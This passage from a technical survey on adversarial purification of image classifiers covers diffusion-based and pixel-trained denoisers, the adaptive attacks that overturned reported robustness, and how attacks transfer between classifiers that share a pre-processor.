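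The argument for a pixel term predicts this result. Testing only on the guiding classifier and the other ResNets would not have revealed the failure. The comparison is imperfect because the failing version also has an extra network and gives the classification loss ten times as much weight. The pixel-wise loss may also improve the images for every classifier. In a separate test on enlarging small photographs, removing it lowered the ResNet-18's own accuracy from 61.8% to 60.9%, a small drop but larger than the variation between repeated runs.

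The benefit of adding guidance to a pixel-wise loss depends on the kind of guidance. Liu and colleagues also tried a label-free version, closer to the stability loss, that matches the classifier's outputs for the restored and original images. It barely helped with noisy photographs. With ResNet-18 as the guide, VGG-16 scored 60.5%, slightly less than with the pixel-wise loss alone. They suspect the noise was too mild to leave much room for improvement. It was much milder than the noise in denoised smoothing.

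Other researchers have combined the two kinds of loss for similar reasons. *When Image Denoising Meets High-Level Vision Tasks* (2017) trained a denoiser with a reconstruction loss and a classification network's loss, and it worked better for segmentation than a denoiser trained only to reconstruct. For certified defences, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) trained a small U-net on Gaussian noise with a weighted pixel-wise loss and a second loss that keeps an encoder's features close to those of the clean image.

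Pixel pre-training did worse in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained the denoiser without surrogates, by querying the target itself. They changed the target's input slightly and estimated the gradient from the change in its output. Estimating the gradient along all 3,072 input directions of a CIFAR-10 image would take too many queries, so they placed an autoencoder between the denoiser and the target. It compresses the image to 192 numbers, few enough to estimate the gradient along each. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-110 with σ = 0.5. At a radius of 0, certified accuracy counts correct votes without requiring any robustness.

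| Training of the denoiser | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| Pixel pre-training, then stability fine-tuning | 59.74 | 42.61 | 26.26 | 11.13 |

Zhang and colleagues think that pre-training leaves the denoiser near a poor solution that fine-tuning can't escape. The training schedules were also very different. Training from scratch lasted 600 passes through the data and began with a learning rate of 0.001, while fine-tuning lasted 200 passes at 0.00001 or less, after 90 passes of pre-training. Some of the gap may reflect how little the pre-trained denoiser could change during fine-tuning.

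Training from scratch also involved pixel-wise losses. Their general objective for this stage adds a pixel-wise loss to the stability loss, and they had already trained the autoencoder to reproduce images pixel by pixel before freezing its decoder. The result is therefore evidence against starting from pixel pre-training, at least with such cautious fine-tuning, but not against keeping a pixel-wise loss during training. For Salman and colleagues, pre-training solved the problem of overfitting to surrogates, which does not arise when the target itself guides P.

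## Diffusion denoisers trained without any classifier

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn only from photographs and random noise. Their training involves no classifier, so they can't overfit to a surrogate. Liao and colleagues' pixel guided denoiser also had no classifier in its loss, but its training images came from attacks on classifiers. Diffusion models are therefore the cleanest test of whether pixel-wise training can protect unfamiliar classifiers.

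### Predicting noise is a way of predicting pixels

Each training step blends a photograph x with Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n.

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the timestep t rises, so xₜ contains more noise at later timesteps. The network receives xₜ and t, and outputs an estimate n̂ of the noise n. The loss is ‖n − n̂‖².

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the photograph, since the blending formula can be solved for the image:

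x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · n̂) / √a.

Substituting xₜ into this formula shows that x̂ − x is just n − n̂ multiplied by √((1 − a)/a). Therefore

‖n − n̂‖² = ‖x̂ − x‖² / σ², where σ² = (1 − a)/a.

The noise loss is the squared pixel error of the restored image divided by the noise variance σ², which is measured after rescaling the blend to give the photograph its original contrast. The same pixel error therefore counts 16 times as much at σ = 0.25 as at σ = 1.

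For any noisy input xₜ, this loss is smallest when x̂ is the average of all the photographs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. A network can't compute that average well without learning which images are likely, so a pixel-wise loss can teach it what photographs look like.

### Adding noise to an attacked image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used ready-made diffusion models as purifiers. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

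1. Blend the image, attacked or not, with Gaussian noise up to a chosen timestep t*.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise, remove a little of it, and add a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Repeat step 2 until the timestep reaches 0.
4. Pass the result to the unchanged classifier.

Too small a t* leaves the attack in place, and too large a t* erases the object. Nie and colleagues stopped at a tenth of the full noise schedule for CIFAR-10 and at 15% for ImageNet. With the usual schedule, a tenth means noise of about 43 steps out of 255 in each pixel value, while the attack changes no value by more than 8. (Defenders usually choose such settings by checking classification accuracy, as Chen and Lu point out, so a classifier can still influence the defence through t*.)

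Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. This result doesn't guarantee that DiffPure restores any particular image. They also derive an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the original, but that limit is never smaller than the perturbation itself.

They then used AutoAttack to attack five classifiers through the purifier, which had one diffusion model per dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two Wide ResNets kept 70.64% and 71.29% accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 kept 40.93%, a Wide ResNet 44.39% and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, 43.18%. Each beat the adversarially trained models in the comparison that shared its architecture and used no extra training data. A denoiser trained only on pixels appeared to protect very different classifiers about equally well.

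### A certified version with four classifiers

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replace the specially trained denoiser in Salman and colleagues' denoised smoothing with a diffusion model. For each noise level σ in the vote, they find the timestep at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², rescale the noisy copy to match, and apply the diffusion model once. The classifier then labels the denoised image x̂, and the certificate is unaffected.

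On ImageNet, they certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for Salman and colleagues and 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. At a radius of 3, however, they certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. They suspect that a diffusion model given a very noisy image tends to invent details, which may belong to the wrong class.

The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for four CIFAR-10 classifiers behind the same diffusion model. "Adapted" means the researchers trained the classifier further on denoised images. The last row shows Salman and colleagues' results when they had access to the classifier.

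| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Vision transformer | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide ResNet, adapted | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, adapted | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| ResNet-110 with a specially trained denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |

### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Salman and colleagues' pixel-only denoisers had already minimised squared pixel error, so the loss can't explain much of the improvement.

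Some of the gain comes from better classifiers. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy is 7 points higher with the vision transformer, which was also trained on a much larger set of photographs, than with the Wide ResNet. But the Wide ResNet and the diffusion model were both trained only on CIFAR-10, and together they still beat the older system by almost 15 points. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues changed the denoiser and the classifier together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

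Training on many noise levels also matters. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with the same loss but different ranges of noise, then measured the vision transformer's accuracy on noisy images after one denoising step.

| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test level only | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| All three test levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
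| The full range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Earlier denoisers were trained on a single noise level, as in the top row. Training on a wider range adds 12 points at σ = 0.5 without changing the loss. Carlini and colleagues did not test the effect of model size separately, but their diffusion models were large, with 50 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 552 million for ImageNet, which may explain some of the remaining gain.

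Pixel training leaves room for improvement. Further training on denoised images raises the Wide ResNet's certified accuracy by 8 points at a radius of 0.5, so the diffusion model's output must have differed somewhat from the images the classifier was first trained on. A guided loss could instead adapt the denoiser to the classifier, but the denoiser might then work less well with other classifiers.

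An image with more pixel error can be easier to classify. A single denoising step gives a blurry average that, in theory, minimises squared error. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that refines the image over 18 steps without adding fresh noise. At σ = 1, it raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but the vision transformer's only from 50.8% to 54.0%. The accuracy lost to blur therefore depends heavily on the classifier, even when the denoiser was trained without one.

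### Why added noise helps

The pixel guided denoiser had to recognise each perturbation to subtract it, and it removed only about half. DiffPure can remove a perturbation without recognising it. In a patch of clear sky, for example, an adversarial pattern of 8 steps under random noise of 43 steps looks like more noise, so a model that has learned that skies are smooth will remove both.

However, the added noise hides the pattern without destroying it. At 8/255, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.17 along any one direction, including the direction of the attack. A detector given the exact pattern could still find it easily, so the defence also depends on the diffusion model treating the pattern as noise when it rebuilds the image.

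Random noise also helps by making the purifier's errors vary from run to run, so they are less likely to line up consistently with a classifier's weights, and random errors are amplified much less. Collaert and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their purifier trained on noise withstood a strong adaptive attack far better than those trained on attacks.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped how purifiers respond to small perturbations and found that they usually smooth or redirect a perturbation instead of reversing it. Purifiers therefore don't seem to work mainly by restoring the original image. This weakens the argument that a defence trained with a pixel-wise loss transfers between classifiers because each one receives nearly the original photograph.

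### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the full model. DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times per image, so storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. This method uses little memory, but the gradient's accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

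In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients directly through a version of the purification process with fewer, larger steps. They ran projected gradient descent for 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step. This attack reduced the accuracy of a Wide ResNet defended by DiffPure to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, reduced accuracy only to 63.60% with the new gradients, so it also overstated the defence's robustness.

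They also tested DISCO, a purifier trained only on a pixel-wise loss but without DiffPure's added noise. Its accuracy fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0%. BPDA is an attack that replaces gradients it can't compute with an approximation. Here it treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Wang, Zheng and colleagues find that this approximation works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression, but not for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean images.

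In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in the gradient code that researchers had used to attack diffusion purifiers. They also objected to judging a random defence by one purification per image, since an attacker whose image fails can submit it again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had raised the same concern in *DiffHammer*.

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers defended by DiffPure. The first column of results is from Nie and colleagues, the second is from Lee and Kim, and the rest are from Kassis and colleagues. In the "any run" column, the attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels any of several purified copies (ten for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet). The last two columns use the label that the classifier gives most often across the copies.

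| Classifier | Original test | Better gradients | Any run | Majority vote | Majority vote, low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.64 | 46.84 | – | – | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 71.29 | 51.13 | 17.19 | 39.45 | 3.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93 | 38.71 | – | – | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | 44.39 | – | 12.11 | 29.69 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 43.18 | – | 21.09 | 32.81 | 0.00 |

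Not all of these columns are comparable. The first two both test one purification per image at the usual budgets, so the 20-point drops on CIFAR-10 mostly reflect better attacks. The "any run" test is harsher because the attacker gets several chances. The low-frequency attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them with LPIPS, a measure of perceived similarity, instead of a per-pixel budget. For a defender who can run several purifications per image, the ordinary majority vote is probably the fairest guide. Under that vote, some protection remains, though much less than Nie and colleagues reported.

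The low-frequency attack's success also fits the explanation of how DiffPure works. Smooth changes look more like part of a photograph than like noise, so the diffusion model is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 and found 0% accuracy for both a version of DiffPure and one-step denoising. Its own diffusion-based purifier was substantially more robust, including against examples transferred from DiffPure. Certificates like Carlini and colleagues' still hold, but they cover only small L2 changes.

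Some of DiffPure's apparent strength came from making gradients hard to compute. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy with fresh noise at each denoising step and 39.86% with a deterministic sampler, a gap of about 31 points. When *ADBM* compared fresh noise with a closely related deterministic sampler under a stronger attack, the gap was less than 5 points (45.83% and 41.21%). The accuracy of MimicDiffusion, a later purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide, fell further, from a reported 92.67% to 25.78%, when Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients, even with a majority vote over 128 copies.

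DiffPure can also make adversarially trained classifiers less robust, as older denoisers did. Nie and colleagues had found that combining the two defences helped, but under Lee and Kim's attack, adding DiffPure lowered one strong adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. The weaker TRADES classifier lost only about one percentage point.

Keeping the output close to the input can also reduce robustness. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, uses a pixel-wise distance during purification to pull the result towards the image it received. This raised clean accuracy by about 2 points but lowered accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack from 38.44% to 24.06%. The received image contains the attack, so pulling the result towards it helps preserve the attack. A pixel-wise training loss avoids this problem because its target is the clean original.

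Oblivious attacks are much less effective, at least at modest budgets. When *ADBM* transferred examples from an undefended Wide ResNet at 8/255, DiffPure kept accuracy at 90.16%. But at 16/255, the OPS attack in the 2026 benchmark got past DiffPure most of the time.

### Fine-tuning a purifier with a classifier

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* fine-tunes a trained purifier on one-step adversarial examples, adding a classification loss computed through a frozen classifier. Its two purifiers, a GAN (a generator trained against a critic) and a masked autoencoder, fill in hidden parts of an image. Before purification, the method hides random patches and may add noise to break up the perturbation.

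With the fine-tuned GAN as the pre-processor, a Wide ResNet's CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.57% to 72.85%, and with the autoencoder it rose from 44.73% to 59.18%. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, roughly 5 and 2 points. AutoAttack can badly overstate the robustness of random defences, so the gains are more informative than the final scores. Under a 20-step attack averaged over random runs, which is closer to what Lee and Kim recommend, a ResNet-18 gained about 6 points.

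The main tests don't measure how well a fine-tuned purifier transfers to a new classifier. The fine-tuning loss keeps a pixel-wise term, but the printed formula compares the purified image with the attacked image instead of the clean one. If the code does the same, that term rewards the purifier for reproducing the perturbation, and only the classification loss directly discourages this.

*AToP* doesn't fine-tune diffusion models, because it would take too long. Generating and training on 1,000 images took 144 minutes with a diffusion model and 62 seconds with the GAN. Dou and colleagues' later purifier also benefited from a classification loss. For models that answer questions about images, *CoDefend* (2025) reports that a general-purpose diffusion model purified attacked images unreliably until the researchers fine-tuned it on adversarial data.

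*ADBM* uses a classifier to create training examples, but not to compute the loss. Each fine-tuning step attacks the diffusion model and a frozen classifier together to search for a perturbation that survives purification. The diffusion model then learns to recover the clean image from a noised version of the attacked one. The loss is still the weighted pixel error, but the network must now predict the adversarial perturbation as well as the random noise. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

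The table shows average percentage accuracy under adaptive attacks with L∞, L1 and L2 budgets on CIFAR-10. The Wide ResNet WRN-70-16 supplied the training attacks for the middle column of results.

| Classifier | DiffPure | Fine-tuned with WRN-70-16 | Fine-tuned with the classifier itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 49.1 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Vision transformer | 39.5 | 43.2 | 45.1 |

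The smaller Wide ResNet gets nearly all of the benefit from the transferred purifier. The vision transformer gets about two thirds, which suggests that some of what the purifier learned was specific to Wide ResNets. These differences are modest given that each test used only 512 images and the results for WRN-70-16 varied by about 2 points between repeated runs.

Most of the gain depends on using a classifier to make the attacks. When *ADBM* was instead trained on perturbations that raised the diffusion model's own loss, average accuracy for WRN-70-16 was 50.1%, one point above DiffPure. Every version used a pixel-wise loss, so the improvement on unseen classifiers came from better training examples.

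DiffPure's diffusion model was trained without a classifier, so it could not overfit to a Wide ResNet. Even so, the DiffPure column shows that protection was about 9 points lower for the vision transformer than for the Wide ResNet. Under L∞ attacks alone, the gap was 17 points, with 42.4% for WRN-28-10 and 25.0% for the transformer. Training without a classifier doesn't make protection equal, because classifiers still differ in how they respond to the errors that remain after purification.

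## Whether attacks transfer between models that share a pre-processor

An organisation that puts one pre-processor P in front of a dozen classifiers saves a lot of training, but all twelve then depend on P. If an attacker finds images that get past P and fool one classifier, the same images may fool the other eleven. How likely this is depends partly on how P affects the classifiers' gradients.

### One Jacobian for every classifier

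Suppose classifiers A and B sit behind the same P. By the chain rule, the input gradients of the two full models are

G_A = Jᵀ g_A and G_B = Jᵀ g_B.

g_A and g_B are the classifiers' own gradients at the cleaned image, and the Jacobian J measures how the cleaned image changes with each input pixel. J is the same in both formulas because it doesn't depend on the classifier. If P barely responds to some change in its input, both full models' gradients have only a small component in the direction of that change.

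An invented example with two pixel values shows the possible effect. Let g_A = (1, 1) and g_B = (1, −1). These gradients are perpendicular, so without P a small step along A's gradient does nothing to B's loss. Now suppose P preserves changes in the first value but shrinks changes in the second to a tenth. The gradients become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

For a step of length ε, the best direct attack on B raises its loss by 1.41ε without P and by 1.00ε with P. The attack computed on A doesn't raise B's loss without P, but raises it by 0.99ε with P. P therefore weakens the direct attack by 29%, but lets an attacker who has never seen B raise its loss almost as much as the direct attack does.

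Sharing P can also make gradients less alike. In the next table, A and P stay the same and only B changes.

| B's gradient at the cleaned image | Cosine with A's | B's gradient at the input | Cosine with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −0.1) | 0.98 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0.1) | −0.98 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 |

In the middle row, A and B respond in opposite ways to the one value that P passes on in full, so an attack on A now helps B. Sharing P therefore increases alignment only if the classifiers tend to respond in the same way to the changes that P lets through.

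With real images, reducing the number of directions has little effect by itself. If P blocked 90% of all directions in an image with 150,528 values and passed the rest equally, the typical size of the cosine between two random gradients would rise only from about 0.003 to about 0.008. For it to reach 0.1, P would have to block all but about 100 directions.

The gradients of separately trained classifiers already agree slightly. According to research on attacking commercial vision-language models, the part of a gradient specific to one model lies mostly in fine image detail. Many purifiers smooth this detail away, so they may mainly remove the part on which classifiers disagree. This is a plausible reason to expect more transfer between classifiers that share a purifier, but the effect needs to be measured.

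The chain rule covers only small changes. A deterministic purifier P gives both classifiers the same image, P(x′), whatever the size of the change, so an attack made on A behind P transfers to B exactly when P(x′) also fools B. P can enlarge the change, as Zhou and colleagues found under adaptive attack, and this makes transfer more likely because a larger change is more likely to fool any classifier.

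### Changing the classifier or the purifier

A direct test would keep P fixed, make attacks through P and one classifier, and try them on other classifiers behind the same P. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, did something similar, but with a purifier they had sabotaged. They trained a diffusion model to clean ordinary images normally but preserve a faint trigger pattern, which they had designed using a ResNet-18. Behind this purifier, CIFAR-10 images with the trigger fooled a ResNet-50 78.6% of the time, a DenseNet-121 78.4% and a DLA-34 79.3%, but a vision transformer only 35.4%.

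The defender would have had little warning, because the sabotage lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 points in the main test. One bad component exposed several classifiers that the attackers had not used. But the trigger still had to fool each classifier after passing through P, which probably explains why the transformer did better. An untampered purifier would remove much more of the trigger.

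Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead kept a ResNet-50 fixed and changed the purifier. They used 500 ImageNet-style images that every system labelled correctly before the attack, and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the attacks' percentage success rates against some of the purifiers. One attack ignores purifiers, one is computed through a simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels, and one is computed through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps.

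| Purifier protecting the ResNet-50 | Attack with no purifier | Attack through averaging filter | Attack through diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 51.4 | 87.6 |
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |

Across all eight purifiers tested, the attack that ignored purifiers succeeded about 16% of the time on average, and the attack through the diffusion purifier succeeded about 79% of the time. (The published average of 80.4% also counts the unprotected ResNet-50.) An attacker therefore doesn't need a copy of the defender's purifier if they have one that is similar enough.

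The averaging filter was too different from DiffPure for attacks to transfer reliably. Attacks made through the filter got past DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, even though both systems used the same classifier. Sharing a classifier therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, and sharing a purifier presumably doesn't either.

An obvious remedy is to give each classifier a different purifier or to switch between purifiers at random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that random switching may fail if the purifiers share weaknesses. In their tests, even methods as different as JPEG compression and diffusion shared weaknesses.

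### Attacking through an imitation

Naseer and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how their purifier, NRP, was trained and has the training data, but doesn't have NRP itself. This attacker trains a similar purifier, puts it in front of a ResNet-152 and attacks the pair. Naseer and colleagues built two such purifiers, a residual network and a U-net, and trained both in the same way as NRP.

The attack combined smoothed gradients and random resizing with BPDA, which runs a defence as usual on the forward pass but uses the gradient of a similar, simpler function on the backward pass. The table shows how often, in per cent, the resulting images fooled six other classifiers at 16/255. The "no purifier" column is for an ordinary attack on the ResNet-152, tested against unprotected targets.

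| Target | No purifier | NRP, attacked through residual imitation | NRP, attacked through U-net imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 77.4 | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| Inception v4 | 77.9 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 74.2 | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 26.9 |
| Inception v3, trained on attacks from several models | 56.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on attacks from several models | 47.7 | 16.1 | 18.8 |

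NRP clearly protects all six classifiers, but the table doesn't show whether the imitations helped the attacker. To find out, we need to compare them with an attack made without accounting for NRP but tested against it. Such an attack, made on the same ResNet-152, fooled the last target 17.8% of the time. Attacks made with the imitations fooled it 16.1% and 18.8% of the time, so the imitations made almost no difference for this classifier.

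NRP may be hard to imitate, but the attack may also have been too weak. It took only ten steps, and Naseer and colleagues don't specify which gradient BPDA used in place of NRP's. Many BPDA attacks treat the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. If this one did, the attack never used the imitation's Jacobian, and the test provides little evidence about a shared Jacobian. Both imitations are ordinary differentiable networks, so the attacker could have computed their gradients exactly.

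Other tests suggest that the choice of gradient matters. In their supplement, Naseer and colleagues used a BPDA-style attack on NRP itself, with a small random step added before purification. A ResNet-152 stayed 63.0% accurate under ten steps of a targeted attack, compared with 73.5% on clean images. Zhou and colleagues attacked a smaller version of NRP through the full model on CIFAR-10, and cut one robust classifier's accuracy by about two thirds. The two attacks used different images, classifiers and goals, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the failure of an approximate attack is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail.

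The table also offers weak evidence that sharing NRP makes the targets fail at more similar rates. Without a purifier, the attack fools the three robust classifiers about two thirds as often as the three ordinary ones. With NRP and the U-net imitation, it fools the two groups almost equally often, at 24.5% and 25.2%. We would expect this if success depended mainly on getting past NRP. But the change is smaller with the residual imitation, and similar rates don't mean that the same images fool each classifier.

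Zhou, Liu and colleagues later ran a similar test with their attack-invariant denoiser on handwritten digits. In one setting the attacker had the real denoiser, and in another the attacker trained an imitation of it. Their denoiser did better than other pre-processing defences in these settings. But digits are much easier to restore than photographs, so the result adds little to what we know about larger images.

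### Attacks made on defended surrogates

Many benchmarks of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested how much this matters in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine attacks on 181 classifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist attacks.

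Attacks were most effective when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of defended targets by an average of 2.54 percentage points, while attacks made on a moderately robust defended surrogate lowered it by 9.00 points. Against undefended targets, attacks made on undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 71.43 points, compared with 20.85 for those made on the defended surrogate. The ImageNet results followed the same pattern, with smaller drops.

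A real attacker would pick the best attack available. Fenaux and colleagues therefore compared two games in which the attacker and the defender each make their best choice without knowing the other's. The attacker can use only undefended surrogates in the first game, but can also use defended ones in the second. Allowing defended surrogates increased the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points on ImageNet.

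On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate lowered defended models' performance by 4.61 points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. The ImageNet figure is less simple because the defender's best strategy there is to use an undefended model about 12% of the time.

The surrogate's robustness made little difference when Fenaux and colleagues tested one surrogate from each tenth of the CIFAR-10 ranking, and the more robust ones did not consistently produce better attacks. An attacker can therefore probably do well with any reasonable defended model. This agrees with Awad and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained sources do much more damage to robust targets.

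The study doesn't give separate results for purifiers, and it didn't test classifiers that share one. Its results suggest that attacks on undefended models can make a system defended by pre-processing look much safer than it is. The main comparison between NRP and older purifiers used only such attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction. When the attacker added a stand-in purifier, the average success rate rose from about 16% to 79%.

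Keeping the defence secret offers limited protection. Fenaux and colleagues estimated, for each attack separately, how much a defender loses by revealing whether a model is defended. The loss was zero in 7 of 18 cases and at most 1.04 percentage points in the others. Athalye and Carlini argue that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place, and that only its exact parameters should count as secret.

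### What a test of defence transfer needs

It is hard to interpret a claim that P protects a new classifier without knowing which model the attack was made on, what the attacker knew about P, which classifier was scored, and how that classifier scored with no pre-processor. Suppose a defender trained P with classifier A and now wants to use it with classifier B. Five tests would separate the main possibilities.

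| Attack made on | Scored on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | B's robustness with no pre-processor |
| B | B behind P | protection from an attacker who ignores P |
| A behind an imitation of P | B behind P | protection from an attacker who knows how P was trained |
| A behind P | B behind P | protection from an attacker who has P but not B |
| B behind P | B behind P | protection from an attacker who has both |

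The bottom row matters most for defence transfer, and the top row shows whether P helps at all. Zhou and colleagues included both rows for JATP, which raised each new classifier's accuracy on clean images but slightly lowered it under adaptive attack. Without the scores for the unprotected classifiers, JATP would have looked like the best of the purifiers compared.

The attacker's knowledge can change the score even more. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser preserved most of the classifier's accuracy under attacks that didn't account for it, but none under Athalye and Carlini's attack on the denoiser and classifier together. Collaert and colleagues report "preprocessor-blind" attacks separately from fully adaptive ones.

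To measure the effect of sharing P, a researcher could compare attacks made on A behind P with attacks made on A behind an imitation of P. The imitation should have the same architecture and training as P and differ only in its random starting weights. If attacks through P fool B much more often, sharing P with A makes B more vulnerable. If both kinds succeed equally often, B would be no safer with a purifier of its own. Naseer and colleagues' test includes attacks through imitations with other architectures, but it doesn't include attacks through NRP and the ResNet-152 for comparison.

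This test needs the same precautions as a transfer matrix: a small perturbation budget, images that every system labels correctly before the attack, and a comparison with the direct attack on B behind P. If P is randomized, the attacker should also average the gradient over several runs of P.

Researchers should also count how often the same image fools both classifiers. If an attack fools A on 20% of images and B on 20%, and the failures are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of images. If P causes every failure, both could be wrong on 20%. An organisation that uses B to check A's answers would then miss five times as many attacks, even though the separate success rates are the same.
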